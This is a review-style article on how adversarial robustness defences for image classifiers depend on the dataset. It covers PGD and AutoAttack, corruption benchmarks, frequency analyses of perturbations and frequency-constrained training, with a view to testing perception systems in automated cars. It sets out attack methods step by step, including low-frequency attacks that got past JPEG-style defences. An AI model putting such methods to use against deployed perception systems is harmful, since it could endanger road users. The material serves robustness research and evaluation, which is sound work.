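# Dataset dependence of adversarial robustness defences and the testing of perception systems

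## Adversarial perturbations, corruptions and spatial frequency

An image classifier is a trained model that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as cat, ship or the digit 7. Classifiers now do this very well on ordinary photographs, but a carefully chosen change, too small for a person to notice, can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Adversarial robustness is the ability to withstand such changes. Since the mid-2010s researchers have proposed many defences, which are training methods or filters intended to provide this robustness, and have mostly tested them on a handful of public image collections. A defence that works on one collection can have no effect on another. Automated cars rely on a perception system, the software that turns camera images into a description of what is on the road. This dependence on the dataset therefore matters to anyone who has to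 judge whether such a system was given the right tests.

### Attacks and budgets

An image classifier takes as input an image $x$, which is a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel. The model computes a score $z_i$ for each category $i$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The loss measures how wrong the result is. It is usually the cross-entropy, $L = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct category. A probability of 0.9 for the correct category gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the average loss over the training images low.

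An attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and searches for a change $\delta$ to the image that makes the loss as high as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The change $\delta$ is an adversarial perturbation, and $\varepsilon$ is its budget. Without a budget the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could paste in a picture of something else.

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can change every value up to the limit, and leaving some values unchanged does not allow larger changes to others. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker can make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many. Budgets are often written as fractions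 of 255 because image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to eight steps.

Nobody can solve the maximisation exactly for a large network, so the standard approach is to approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put PGD forward as the strongest attack that uses only the gradient of the loss. With the ℓ∞ norm, PGD runs as follows.

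1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives, for every value, the direction that would raise the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Project: pull any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to the limit, and any value outside the range 0 to 1 back inside it.
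5. Go back to step 2, for as many rounds as the tester can afford.

In symbols, each round computes $x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$, where $\Pi$ is the projection. (Despite its name, the attack climbs.)

Adversarial accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget, and it depends on both. Mądry and colleagues tested one network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, at a budget of 8/255. It correctly classified 87.3% of the unaltered images, 56.1% after a single-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. An adversarial accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the worst perturbation within the budget, and a better attack can lower that bound.

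Measured adversarial accuracy sometimes falls a long way under a stronger attack, because PGD can fail for reasons that have little to do with robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced such failures to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. When a model is so confident that $p_y$ is almost exactly 1, the computer rounds the gradient to zero and PGD has no direction to step in. When they divided all the scores of one published CIFAR-10 defence by a constant, which does not change its decisions, the same attack became effective. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks that need no tuning: two versions of PGD that set their own step size, the gradient-based attack FAB, and Square Attack, which queries the model without using gradients. They tested it on more than 50 published models.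 Adversarial accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but two of them, and the drop exceeded 10% for 13.

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

where $S$ is the set of perturbations that the attacker may use and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current model, in their CIFAR-10 runs seven PGD steps of 2/255 each. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, carried out on the attacked images instead of the originals. If the final loss is small, no perturbation in $S$ can do much harm. Nothing in the formula rewards resistance to a perturbation outside $S$, and the average runs over one dataset.

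Results in the same paper hint at how much the data matter. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the recipe gave 89.3% adversarial accuracy against the strongest PGD attack at a budget of 0.3, more than nine times the budget at which the CIFAR-10 network reached 45.8%. The two networks also differed in design, so the data may not explain the whole difference. But MNIST images are close to pure black and white, which probably leaves a lot of room to change a pixel's brightness without affecting what identifies the digit.

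### Corruptions and perturbation families

Most things that go wrong with a camera image involve no attacker. A corruption is a change that nobody chose in order to make the model fail, such as sensor noise, motion blur, glare or fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, separate the two by what the tester measures. For corruptions it is an average,

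$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[P(f(c(x)) = y)\right]$$

that is, the probability that the classifier $f$ is right on a corrupted image, averaged over corruptions $c$ from a collection $C$ and ideally weighted by how often each occurs in the world. For adversarial perturbations it is the worst case within a small budget. Size does not separate them. Thick fog alters a picture far more than 8/255 per pixel does, and a model may still cope better with the fog, because fog does not depend on the model's weaknesses.

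The ImageNet-C benchmark from the same paper applies 15 types of corruption, drawn from noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts, at five levels of severity each. Every model is tested on the same fixed set of image files. In an adversarial test, the tester must instead compute the perturbations afresh against each model, so the result is only as reliable as that computation.

Both kinds of test need to state precisely what they cover. A perturbation family is a defined set of input changes with a stated range of strengths, such as all changes of at most 8/255 per pixel, or fog at 50 to 200 m visibility. The range matters because the same kind of noise can be harmless at one strength and destructive at another. Without it, "robust to fog" could describe a model tested only in light haze. Hendrycks and Dietterich score every corruption at all five severities largely for this reason.

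### Splitting an image into frequencies

Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness varies across an image. The sky and the overall shape of a lorry are mostly low frequency, while grass, fabric and sharp edges contain high frequencies. A transform measures these frequencies by rewriting the image as a sum of wave patterns.

The discrete Fourier transform takes one colour channel of an image with $n \times n$ pixels and expresses it as a weighted sum of $n \times n$ patterns of stripes, which differ in direction and in how many stripes fit across the picture. Each pattern gets a coefficient, a complex number that records how strong the pattern is and where its stripes fall. The discrete cosine transform does a similar job with cosines alone, so its coefficients are ordinary real numbers. For a row of $N$ pixels $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency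 Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, give the coefficient at frequency $k$ as

$$g[k] = \lambda_k \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n \cos\frac{(2n+1)k\pi}{2N}$$

with $\lambda_0 = \sqrt{1/N}$ and $\lambda_k = \sqrt{2/N}$ for the rest. With only two pixels the formula reduces to $g[0] = (x_0+x_1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $g[1] = (x_0-x_1)/\sqrt{2}$, a scaled sum and a scaled difference. Pixels of 0.6 and 0.4 give coefficients of about 0.71 and 0.14: a good deal of overall brightness and a little contrast. An inverse transform recovers the pixels exactly.

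The squares of the coefficients add up to the same total as the squares of the pixels (0.52 in this example), so an ℓ2 budget, unlike an ℓ∞ budget, can be divided among frequencies. Step 3 of PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient, which turns a smooth wave into hard-edged stripes, and hard edges need high frequencies. Maiya and colleagues note that, for this reason, an ℓ∞ perturbation aimed at low frequencies spreads into others, while an ℓ2 perturbation stays within the chosen frequencies.

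Filtering an image means taking its Fourier transform, multiplying the coefficients by a mask of ones and zeros, and transforming back. Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, arrange the coefficients with the lowest frequencies in the middle. Their low-pass version $x_i^{low}$ keeps only a central square of $2i \times 2i$ coefficients, and their high-pass version $x_i^{high}$ keeps only the coefficients outside it, so the two add up to the original. On a 32×32 image, $i = 4$ leaves 64 of 1,024 coefficients in the low-pass version, which looks heavily blurred. A smaller $i$ makes the low-pass filter harsher but the high-pass filter milder.

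Natural images have most of their energy in low frequencies, but high frequencies also contain information that classifiers can use. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested models on severely filtered photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. Accuracy stayed above 30% on low-pass images that looked like blobs of colour, and reached 50% on high-pass images whose content people could hardly see. A classifier will use any information that predicts the label, including information a person could not use.

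### Four image collections

Most of the experiments on frequency and robustness use the same few datasets. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels, 50,000 of them for training. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists its ten classes as airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) also has 32×32 colour images, but its ten classes are the digits 0 to 9, cropped from photographs of house numbers in Google Street View. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Street View House Numbers* lists 73,257 training images, 26,032 test images and about 531,000 easier extra images, and notes that neighbouring digits often appear at the sides. The two datasets are useful to compare because they have the same image size and number of classes, so neither can explain why a defence behaves differently on them.

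ImageNet is much larger and more varied. Researchers normally mean the version used in an annual competition, which *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes. The photographs come from Flickr and other search engines, and each has one label out of 1,000. The 2012 edition has 1,431,167 annotated images. The photographs come in many sizes, and researchers usually resize and crop them to 224×224 pixels. TinyImageNet is a reduced version with 200 of the classes at 64×64. Bernhard and colleagues made another reduced version, Small ImageNet, by merging ImageNet categories into ten broad classes with 3,000 training images each and keeping the 224×224 size.

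### The same budget on different image sizes

An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a larger ℓ2 change to an ImageNet image than to a CIFAR-10 image, so two models attacked with that budget, one on each dataset, have not faced the same test. A 32×32 colour CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 norm of $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255$, or about 1.7. A 224×224 colour ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so the same budget allows an ℓ2 change of about 12.2. The ratio between the two norms is exactly seven, the same as the ratio of the side lengths.

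| Image size | Values per image | Largest ℓ2 change at 4/255 | Largest ℓ2 change at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 (CIFAR-10, SVHN) | 3,072 | 0.87 | 1.74 |
| 64×64 (TinyImageNet) | 12,288 | 1.74 | 3.48 |
| 224×224 (ImageNet) | 150,528 | 6.09 | 12.17 |

Researchers have set perturbation budgets across datasets in different ways. Bernhard and colleagues used 0.03, just under 8/255, on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Maiya and colleagues used 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on TinyImageNet and ImageNet. This happens to give CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet the same maximum ℓ2 norm, while ImageNet's is still three and a half times as large. Yin and colleagues added wave-pattern noise to each colour channel, with an ℓ2 norm of 4 on CIFAR-10 and 15.7 on ImageNet. The ImageNet noise was larger in total but was spread over 224×224 pixels, so it was fainter at a typical pixel, about 18/255 compared with 32/255 on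 CIFAR-10.

Fixing the ℓ2 norm instead would not make the tests equal either. A change of 1.74 spread evenly over a 224×224 image moves each value by little more than 1/255, and few people would call that the same challenge. There may be no way to equate perturbation sizes across datasets, because a perturbation's effect depends on which image features determine the label. A house number is a few thick strokes, whereas telling one dog breed from another may depend on coat texture, which a faint change can disturb. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have identical entries in the table but contain very different pictures, and the frequencies at which models are vulnerable also differ between datasets. It is therefore unclear how much a good robustness score on one dataset, against one perturbation family, implies about another dataset or family.

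## Which frequencies adversarial perturbations use

For several years, many researchers believed that adversarial perturbations were high-frequency noise, whatever the dataset. The belief had some support. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) noted in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* that attacks with an unrestricted search space almost always produce small pixel-by-pixel changes scattered over the image. Because people do not notice these changes, it seemed natural to conclude that they were fine detail. Early defences also supported the belief, since JPEG compression and Gaussian blur both remove fine detail and both had some success at first.

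Maiya and colleagues did a lot to overturn the belief that adversarial perturbations are mainly high-frequency, and they object to the reasoning behind it. Most of the experiments supporting it used CIFAR-10, and it is doubtful that the blurring filters work on TinyImageNet or ImageNet. If blurring an attacked image restores the right answer, the perturbation may well have been in the high frequencies. But there is no equivalent test for low-frequency perturbations, because removing the low frequencies also removes much of what identifies the object.

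Yin and colleagues ran PGD on every test image, kept the successful attacks, subtracted the original image from the attacked one, and averaged the Fourier magnitudes of the differences. For a normally trained model, the perturbations were spread almost evenly across all frequencies. Photographs have mostly low-frequency energy, so an even spread looks high-frequency by comparison, which probably accounts for part of the belief that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency. For an adversarially trained model, the perturbations moved towards low frequencies and resembled natural images. Yin and colleagues warn that such statistics depend on how the attacker builds the perturbation, and this warning applies to everything below.

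### Attacks that use only low frequencies

Adversarial perturbations can succeed without high frequencies. Guo and colleagues showed this on ImageNet by letting the attacker change only the lowest eighth of the cosine-transform coefficients in each direction, or 2,352 of 150,528. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which sets no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation and searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The restricted attack still succeeded on every image, but its mean squared change was about two and a half times as large as that of the unrestricted attack. With 588 coefficients it succeeded on 95.5% of images, and with 147 on 56.0%.

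Guo and colleagues also added random noise to 1,000 ImageNet images. Noise drawn from only the low-frequency coefficients fooled the model more often than noise of the same size drawn from all of them. Perturbations that fool the model therefore seem to be more common at low frequencies, which helps an attacker who can only send images to a model and see its outputs. When they restricted one such attack, the boundary attack, to low frequencies, it needed a median of about 1,000 queries, a quarter of what it needed without the restriction. The restricted attacks also succeeded against JPEG compression.

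*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) tested whether restricting a perturbation to low frequencies helps an attacker only because it leaves less to search. It compared four masks on the perturbation's cosine transform, which kept low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies. The targets included the four best defences from a 2017 competition on ImageNet attacks and defences. The low-frequency mask beat the other three in every setting, so the smaller search space does not explain its advantage.

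The low-frequency attack was less effective against an undefended network than an attack with no frequency restriction. But it worked about as well against an adversarially trained network as against the undefended one, whereas the unrestricted attack became much less effective. The competition's winning defence, which placed a trained denoiser in front of the adversarially trained network, gave no protection against low-frequency perturbations. Sharma and colleagues infer that the apparent robustness of these defences depended on the perturbations being high-frequency.

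However, the low-frequency perturbations were visible to people at the competition's budget of 16/255, and their advantage disappeared on CIFAR-10. Sharma and colleagues attributed the disappearance to image size, since a 32×32 image does not have a rich enough range of frequencies. Image content could also be responsible.

### The Fourier heat map

To find out which frequencies matter, a tester needs a separate measurement for each frequency. Yin and colleagues introduced a way to get these measurements without an attack.

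1. Choose a frequency, given by a position $(i,j)$ in the Fourier transform, and build the stripe pattern $U_{i,j}$ that contains only that frequency. Scale it to an ℓ2 norm of 1.
2. For each test image $x$, form $x + r v U_{i,j}$ in every colour channel, where $v$ sets the strength and $r$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random.
3. Record the model's error rate on these images.
4. Colour the point $(i,j)$ on a map by that error rate, with the lowest frequencies in the middle, and repeat for the other frequencies.

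On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, normally trained models made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Some single patterns at the strength used for the ImageNet map pushed accuracy below 30%. Yin and colleagues think this is why JPEG compression fails as a defence, since an attacker who cannot use high frequencies will find errors at lower ones.

The stripes don't depend on the model, so the heat map measures average-case sensitivity and is closer to a corruption test than to an attack. For ImageNet, Yin and colleagues show only the central 63×63 frequencies, which on a 224×224 image reach a little over a quarter of the way to the highest frequency. Readers can therefore mistake the outer edge of the map for high frequency, when it is still low to middle frequency by most definitions.

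### Perturbation gradients

Maiya and colleagues measure how strongly a model reacts to each frequency of an actual adversarial perturbation.

1. Attack an image with PGD to get $x+\delta$.
2. Take the model's largest score, $z_{\max}$, and compute its gradient with respect to $\delta$. This has one value for each value in the image.
3. Apply the discrete cosine transform $D$ to that gradient.
4. Average the result over the validation images.

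The transform preserves lengths and angles, so each coefficient of the transformed gradient is exactly the slope of the score with respect to the same coefficient of the perturbation:

$$D(\nabla_\delta z_{\max})[k] = \frac{\partial z_{\max}}{\partial D(\delta)[k]}$$

A large value of the transformed gradient at frequency $k$ means that a slight change to the perturbation at that frequency changes the score a lot. Maiya and colleagues also treat the transformed gradient as proportional to the perturbation's own spectrum. This is a reasonable approximation for a single ℓ2 step, which follows the gradient, but it is less reliable under ℓ∞, where each step keeps only the signs of the gradient's entries.

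The frequency numbers run from 0 to 63, in the zigzag order JPEG uses for its 8×8 blocks. This suggests that the images are transformed block by block, in which case "low" would be defined in cycles per pixel rather than cycles per image. A block spans a quarter of the width of a CIFAR-10 image but one twenty-eighth of the width of an ImageNet image.

### DCT-PGD and its leak

A slope says how a model reacts to a very small change. To see how much damage an attacker can do with a given frequency, Maiya and colleagues built DCT-PGD, a version of PGD limited to chosen frequencies. Each round computes the gradient of the loss, transforms it, sets the unwanted coefficients to zero with a mask $M$, and transforms back:

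$$g_f = D^{-1}\left(M \odot D(\nabla_x L)\right)$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The attacker then takes a step of size $\alpha$, which depends on the norm:

$$\delta_f = \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}(g_f) \;\; \text{under } \ell_\infty, \qquad \delta_f = \alpha \, \frac{g_f}{\|g_f\|_2} \;\; \text{under } \ell_2$$

The sign function in the ℓ∞ step causes the leak into other frequencies, as a row of four pixels shows. Suppose the masked gradient is the lowest-frequency non-constant cosine, with values 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92. Its only non-zero coefficient is at $k=1$. The sign function turns it into 1, 1, −1, −1, which has coefficients of about 1.85 at $k=1$ and −0.77 at $k=3$. The highest frequency in the row, which the mask had set to zero, now has 15% of the energy (the sum of the squared coefficients).

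Maiya and colleagues kept the sign step so that their attack would work with AutoAttack. As a result, some of the success of a "low-frequency" attack under ℓ∞ may come from high frequencies. Sharma and colleagues addressed this by applying the mask again to the finished perturbation. Zhang, Luo and colleagues found in *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness* (2024) that the sign and clipping steps had large effects in many cases. Their variant drops both steps and rescales the masked gradient so that the average change per value, instead of the largest, equals the step size. It stays within the band but no longer keeps to an ℓ∞ budget, and its low-frequency perturbations are easier to see.

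### Results on CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and ImageNet

Maiya and colleagues measured the perturbation gradients of ResNet-18, a common convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the image). On CIFAR-10, the gradients of a normally trained model were largest at high frequencies and moved to lower frequencies after adversarial training. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, they were already at low to middle frequencies, and adversarial training only concentrated them there further. The common claim that adversarial training makes a model rely on low frequencies instead of high ones therefore seems to reflect a property of CIFAR-10 more than a general effect of adversarial training.

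Maiya and colleagues found the same result with DCT-PGD, which they used to attack one frequency at a time and measure the remaining accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the normally trained model was most vulnerable at high frequencies and the adversarially trained model at low frequencies. On the other two datasets, both kinds of model had the same pattern of vulnerability, and adversarial training raised accuracy across the whole frequency range. A band-limited version of AutoAttack gave similar results. At their budget of 4/255, a quarter of the competition's, low-frequency perturbations on the larger datasets were too faint for a person to notice.

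In a third experiment, which involved no attack, Maiya and colleagues divided the 64 frequencies into four equal bands and trained models on images from which they had randomly deleted part of one band. They used nine deletion rates for each band, giving 36 models per dataset, and tested them all on ordinary images. Deleting 90% of the lowest band (frequencies 0 to 15) reduced accuracy by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Heavy deletion in the highest band made little or no difference except on CIFAR-10.

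These numbers measure what a model needs to learn the task, which may differ from what an attacker can exploit. The two agree here, which suggests a connection. But the datasets also differ in image size and in number of classes (10, 200 and 1,000), and these differences may explain some of the gap between 2 points and 35. A model that only has to tell cats from ships can probably lose more of the image and still classify it correctly.

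Maiya and colleagues checked the gradient measurement in three ways. VGG-16, an older convolutional design, gave the same pattern as ResNet-18. An ℓ2 attack gave the same pattern as the ℓ∞ attack, so the sign step did not create it. They also found similar behaviour after shrinking the ImageNet and TinyImageNet pictures and retraining the models, which is evidence against Sharma and colleagues' suggestion that CIFAR-10 is different because its pictures are small. None of these checks covers the deletion experiment or the band-limited attacks, so the leak could still affect the DCT-PGD results.

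The same team published this work at the British Machine Vision Conference as *Unifying the Harmonic Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Robustness* (2023). Other researchers had already reached similar results. *Rethinking Adversarial Examples Exploiting Frequency-Based Analysis* (2021) compared six attack methods on three datasets and found that the spectrum of successful perturbations varied from dataset to dataset. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) reports that, on ImageNet, perturbations made against an adversarially trained model had more low-frequency energy than those made against an ordinary one, which fits the further concentration that Maiya and colleagues saw.

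### The model matters as well as the dataset

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, accept that the dataset affects which frequencies perturbations use and argue that the model does too. An attacker computes a perturbation from an image and a model, so either could affect its spectrum. Huang and colleagues trained three ResNet-18 models per dataset: one normally, one adversarially, and one on low-pass filtered images. They then averaged the spectra of PGD perturbations over 2,000 test images. Perturbations against the model trained on filtered images were more concentrated at low frequencies than those against the normally trained model, and on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet their spectra had the same square outline as the filter.

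This extends Maiya and colleagues' result more than it contradicts it. They compared datasets under a fixed training recipe, and when they changed the recipe, the perturbations against their CIFAR-10 models shifted from high to low frequencies.

Huang and colleagues also give the best evidence that image size is not the main cause. They filtered finished perturbations, added what was left to clean images and measured the damage. At the same filter width, the high-frequency part of a perturbation did more harm than the low-frequency part on CIFAR-10, but less on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. CIFAR-100 has the same 32×32 format as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of 10, so the classes a model has to tell apart may matter more than the number of pixels. The heat maps were less clear, since normally trained models on both CIFAR datasets were sensitive at both low and high frequencies.

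### The same bands on every dataset

*Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) appears to contradict all of this. It reports that perturbations occupy the same bands on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The study used a wavelet packet decomposition, which splits an image into a low-frequency half, *a*, and a high-frequency half, *d*, then splits every band in the same way twice more to make eight bands. The lowest, *aaa*, contains the colour, brightness and rough shapes, and *daa* is the upper half of the low band *aa*.

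For each band, they computed the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked images, which is 1 when the two differ only in scale and lower otherwise. They took low similarity to mean a large perturbation. Similarity was lowest in *daa* and next lowest in *dad* for every dataset, model and attack they tried. It averaged 0.65 in *daa* and 0.9996 in *aaa*.

The trouble is that cosine similarity compares the perturbation with whatever the image already has in that band. If the perturbation $n$ is roughly perpendicular to the image content $f$, then

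$$\cos = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \|n\|^2/\|f\|^2}}$$

A similarity of 0.65 means that the perturbation has about 1.4 times as much energy as the image in that band, and 0.9996 means about 0.0008 times as much. So *aaa* would contain more of the perturbation than *daa* if the image had over 1,700 times as much energy in *aaa* as in *daa*. This is quite possible for a photograph, because all of its overall brightness falls in *aaa*. The ranking may be the same on all three datasets mainly because photographs have similar distributions of energy across the bands.

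Their own attack experiment supports this reading. When they limited a query-based attack to a single band, it succeeded 95.5% of the time in *aaa*, the band where clean and attacked images looked most alike, compared with 82.2% in *dad* and 63.7% in *daa*. This does not show that low frequencies are the weak point of that model either, because they did not attack the other five bands separately, and because random search benefits from the density of harmful directions that Guo and colleagues found at low frequencies.

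### What counts as low

Zhang, Luo and colleagues' ImageNet results also seem to conflict with the claim that ImageNet models are weakest at low to middle frequencies. They ran a band-limited PGD attack, with the sign step, against an ordinary network with a normal accuracy of about 73%. Each band was a ring in the Fourier transform, 15 units wide, with the highest frequencies at a radius of nearly 160. Of the rings in the table below, the lowest-frequency one did the least harm. The coefficient counts are the approximate areas of the rings.

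| Ring (radius) | Coefficients per colour channel | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | about 700 | 17.5% |
| 15–30 | about 2,100 | 4.8% |
| 45–60 | about 4,900 | 5.1% |
| 75–90 | about 7,800 | 3.0% |
| 90–105 | about 9,200 | 3.9% |

The rings have equal widths but very different areas. An attacker limited to the lowest ring can change less than a tenth as many coefficients as one limited to the ring from 75 to 90, but still reduces accuracy from 73% to 17.5%. Maiya and colleagues' four bands each contain a quarter of the frequencies. If they transformed the image in 8×8 blocks, their lowest band on a 224×224 image would reach a radius of roughly 40 to 60 in Zhang, Luo and colleagues' units, and the next band would reach almost 100. Maiya and colleagues' "low to middle" range would therefore include most of the frequencies that Zhang, Luo and colleagues tested, and the two sets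 of results are compatible.

### Where the energy is and where the damage appears

*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the important differences for convolutional networks are at middle to high frequencies, across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet and four attacks. For vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate them to one another, it reports that the differences are at low to middle frequencies.

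The researchers attacked each image in the usual way, then blurred the whole attacked image and its clean version with a low-pass filter. They compared the model's accuracy on the two as they raised the filter's cutoff frequency. With a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the attacked images rose to a peak of about 40% and then fell to zero. The accuracy gap between clean and attacked images was almost nothing under heavy blur and grew as the filter let in higher frequencies.

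Heavy blur leaves little accuracy for an attack to remove. Huang and colleagues' normally trained ResNet-18 scored 17.9% on clean CIFAR-10 images when the blur filter kept only the central 8×8 of the 32×32 frequencies, and 18.4% on TinyImageNet when it kept the central 32×32 of 64×64. At those settings, an attack cannot lower accuracy by more than these amounts, however harmful the low-frequency part of the perturbation is.

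A second difficulty is that the filter width at which accuracy starts to fall is a poor guide to which frequencies the perturbation uses. Zhang, Luo and colleagues took ImageNet pictures that networks could classify from low frequencies alone and attacked them in chosen bands, using the variant of their attack that does not leak into other bands. When the attack changed only low frequencies, the networks could still classify a blurred version of the attacked picture correctly. They went wrong once the higher frequencies were restored, even though the attack had not changed those frequencies.

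Chen and colleagues also avoided the problem of blur by combining the low frequencies of an attacked image with the high frequencies of the clean one, and the other way round, so that the picture stayed complete. On CIFAR-10, the middle and high frequencies of the attacked image caused the harm to a normally trained ResNet-18, while the low and middle frequencies caused it for an adversarially trained one. Maiya and colleagues had found the same thing on that dataset.

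These studies conflict less than their summaries suggest. The energy of a perturbation, the success of an attack limited to one band, and the similarity of clean and attacked images are different quantities, and a band can rank high on one and low on another. Where researchers limited an attack to a band, or filtered the perturbation alone, the results depended on the dataset. The transformer result adds to the work of Maiya and colleagues, who tested only convolutional networks, and it agrees with Huang and colleagues' view that the model matters. However, it comes from the blurring experiment, and transformers may simply keep more of their accuracy under blur, which would leave more accuracy for an attack to remove at low frequencies.

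Chen and colleagues go too far in suggesting that filtering out middle and high frequencies can effectively reduce the vulnerability of convolutional networks, because the attacker in their experiments computed the perturbation without taking the filter into account. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, would put the perturbation in the frequencies that the filter lets through, as Guo and colleagues did to get past JPEG compression. Training on low-pass filtered images does not solve this. Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model trained this way classified 92% of unaltered images correctly, but its accuracy was 0.05% under a PGD attack at 8/255.

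## Frequency constraints in the training loss

Training on blurred images discards fine detail. Bernhard and colleagues instead trained on complete images and added a penalty to the loss whenever filtering an image changed the model's scores. Research on human vision suggests that people recognise things mainly from low frequencies, and they wanted to know whether a model pushed to do the same would be harder to attack. The penalty apparently made models harder to attack on SVHN, but the same kind of penalty gave no benefit on CIFAR-10 with the same budget.

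### The loss

Let $f(x)$ be the list of scores, also called logits, that the model gives an image $x$. The loss is

$$L^{freq}_{i,j}(\theta,x,y) = L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda_1 P_i + \lambda_2 Q_j$$

with the two penalties

$$P_i = \|f(x_i^{low}) - f(x)\|_2^2, \qquad Q_j = \|f(x_j^{high}) - f(x)\|_2^2$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the complete image. $P_i$ is the squared distance between the scores for the image and the scores for its low-pass version at filter size $i$, and $Q_j$ is the same for the high-pass version at size $j$. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ scale the low-frequency and high-frequency penalties, respectively. Setting either weight to zero removes the corresponding constraint.

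Suppose a two-category model scores a photograph 5 for ship and 1 for truck, and scores the blurred photograph 3 and 2. The second term is $\lambda_1(2^2 + 1^2) = 5\lambda_1$, even though the model chooses the same category both times. Training can reduce this term by making the scores depend less on the detail that the blur removed. The low-frequency constraint therefore penalises reliance on high frequencies, and the high-frequency constraint penalises reliance on low frequencies.

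A model can satisfy the low-frequency constraint perfectly and still be easy to attack. Suppose a model first blurs every image, so that $f(x_i) = g(x_i^{low})$ for some function $g$. Blurring again with the same filter changes nothing, so $f(x_i^{low}) = f(x_i)$ and the penalty is zero on every image. But $g can be any function, including a network that a faint low-frequency perturbation always fools. The low-pass CIFAR-10 model that Huang and colleagues trained comes close to this case, with 0.05% accuracy under PGD. Models trained the same way on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet had 0%.

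The constraint doesn't fully protect the high frequencies either. It compares the scores of an image and its blurred version, which differ only in the image's own fine detail, but an attacker can add high-frequency patterns that the image does not contain. In a linear model with a single score $w \cdot x$, where $w$ holds one weight per value in the image, the penalty is $\lambda_1 (w \cdot x_i^{high})^2$. Averaged over many photographs, this pushes down the weight at each high frequency roughly in proportion to the energy that photographs have there. That energy is very low at the top of the range, but the attacker's budget does not shrink in the same way.

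### Results on three datasets

Bernhard and colleagues attacked each trained model using PGD with full access to the model and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, they tried each single constraint at filter sizes 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the combined constraint at six pairs of sizes. On Small ImageNet, where each training run took more computation, they chose from sizes 10, 20, 40 and 60.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, one constraint | Best adversarial accuracy, one constraint | Best adversarial accuracy, both constraints |
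|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.93–0.96 | 0.41 (low-frequency, size 6) | 0.30 (low-pass 6, high-pass 3) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.74–0.92 | 0.0 | 0.12 (low-pass 5, high-pass 3) |
| Small ImageNet | 0.88–0.92 | 0.0 | 0.36 (low-pass 40, high-pass 20) |

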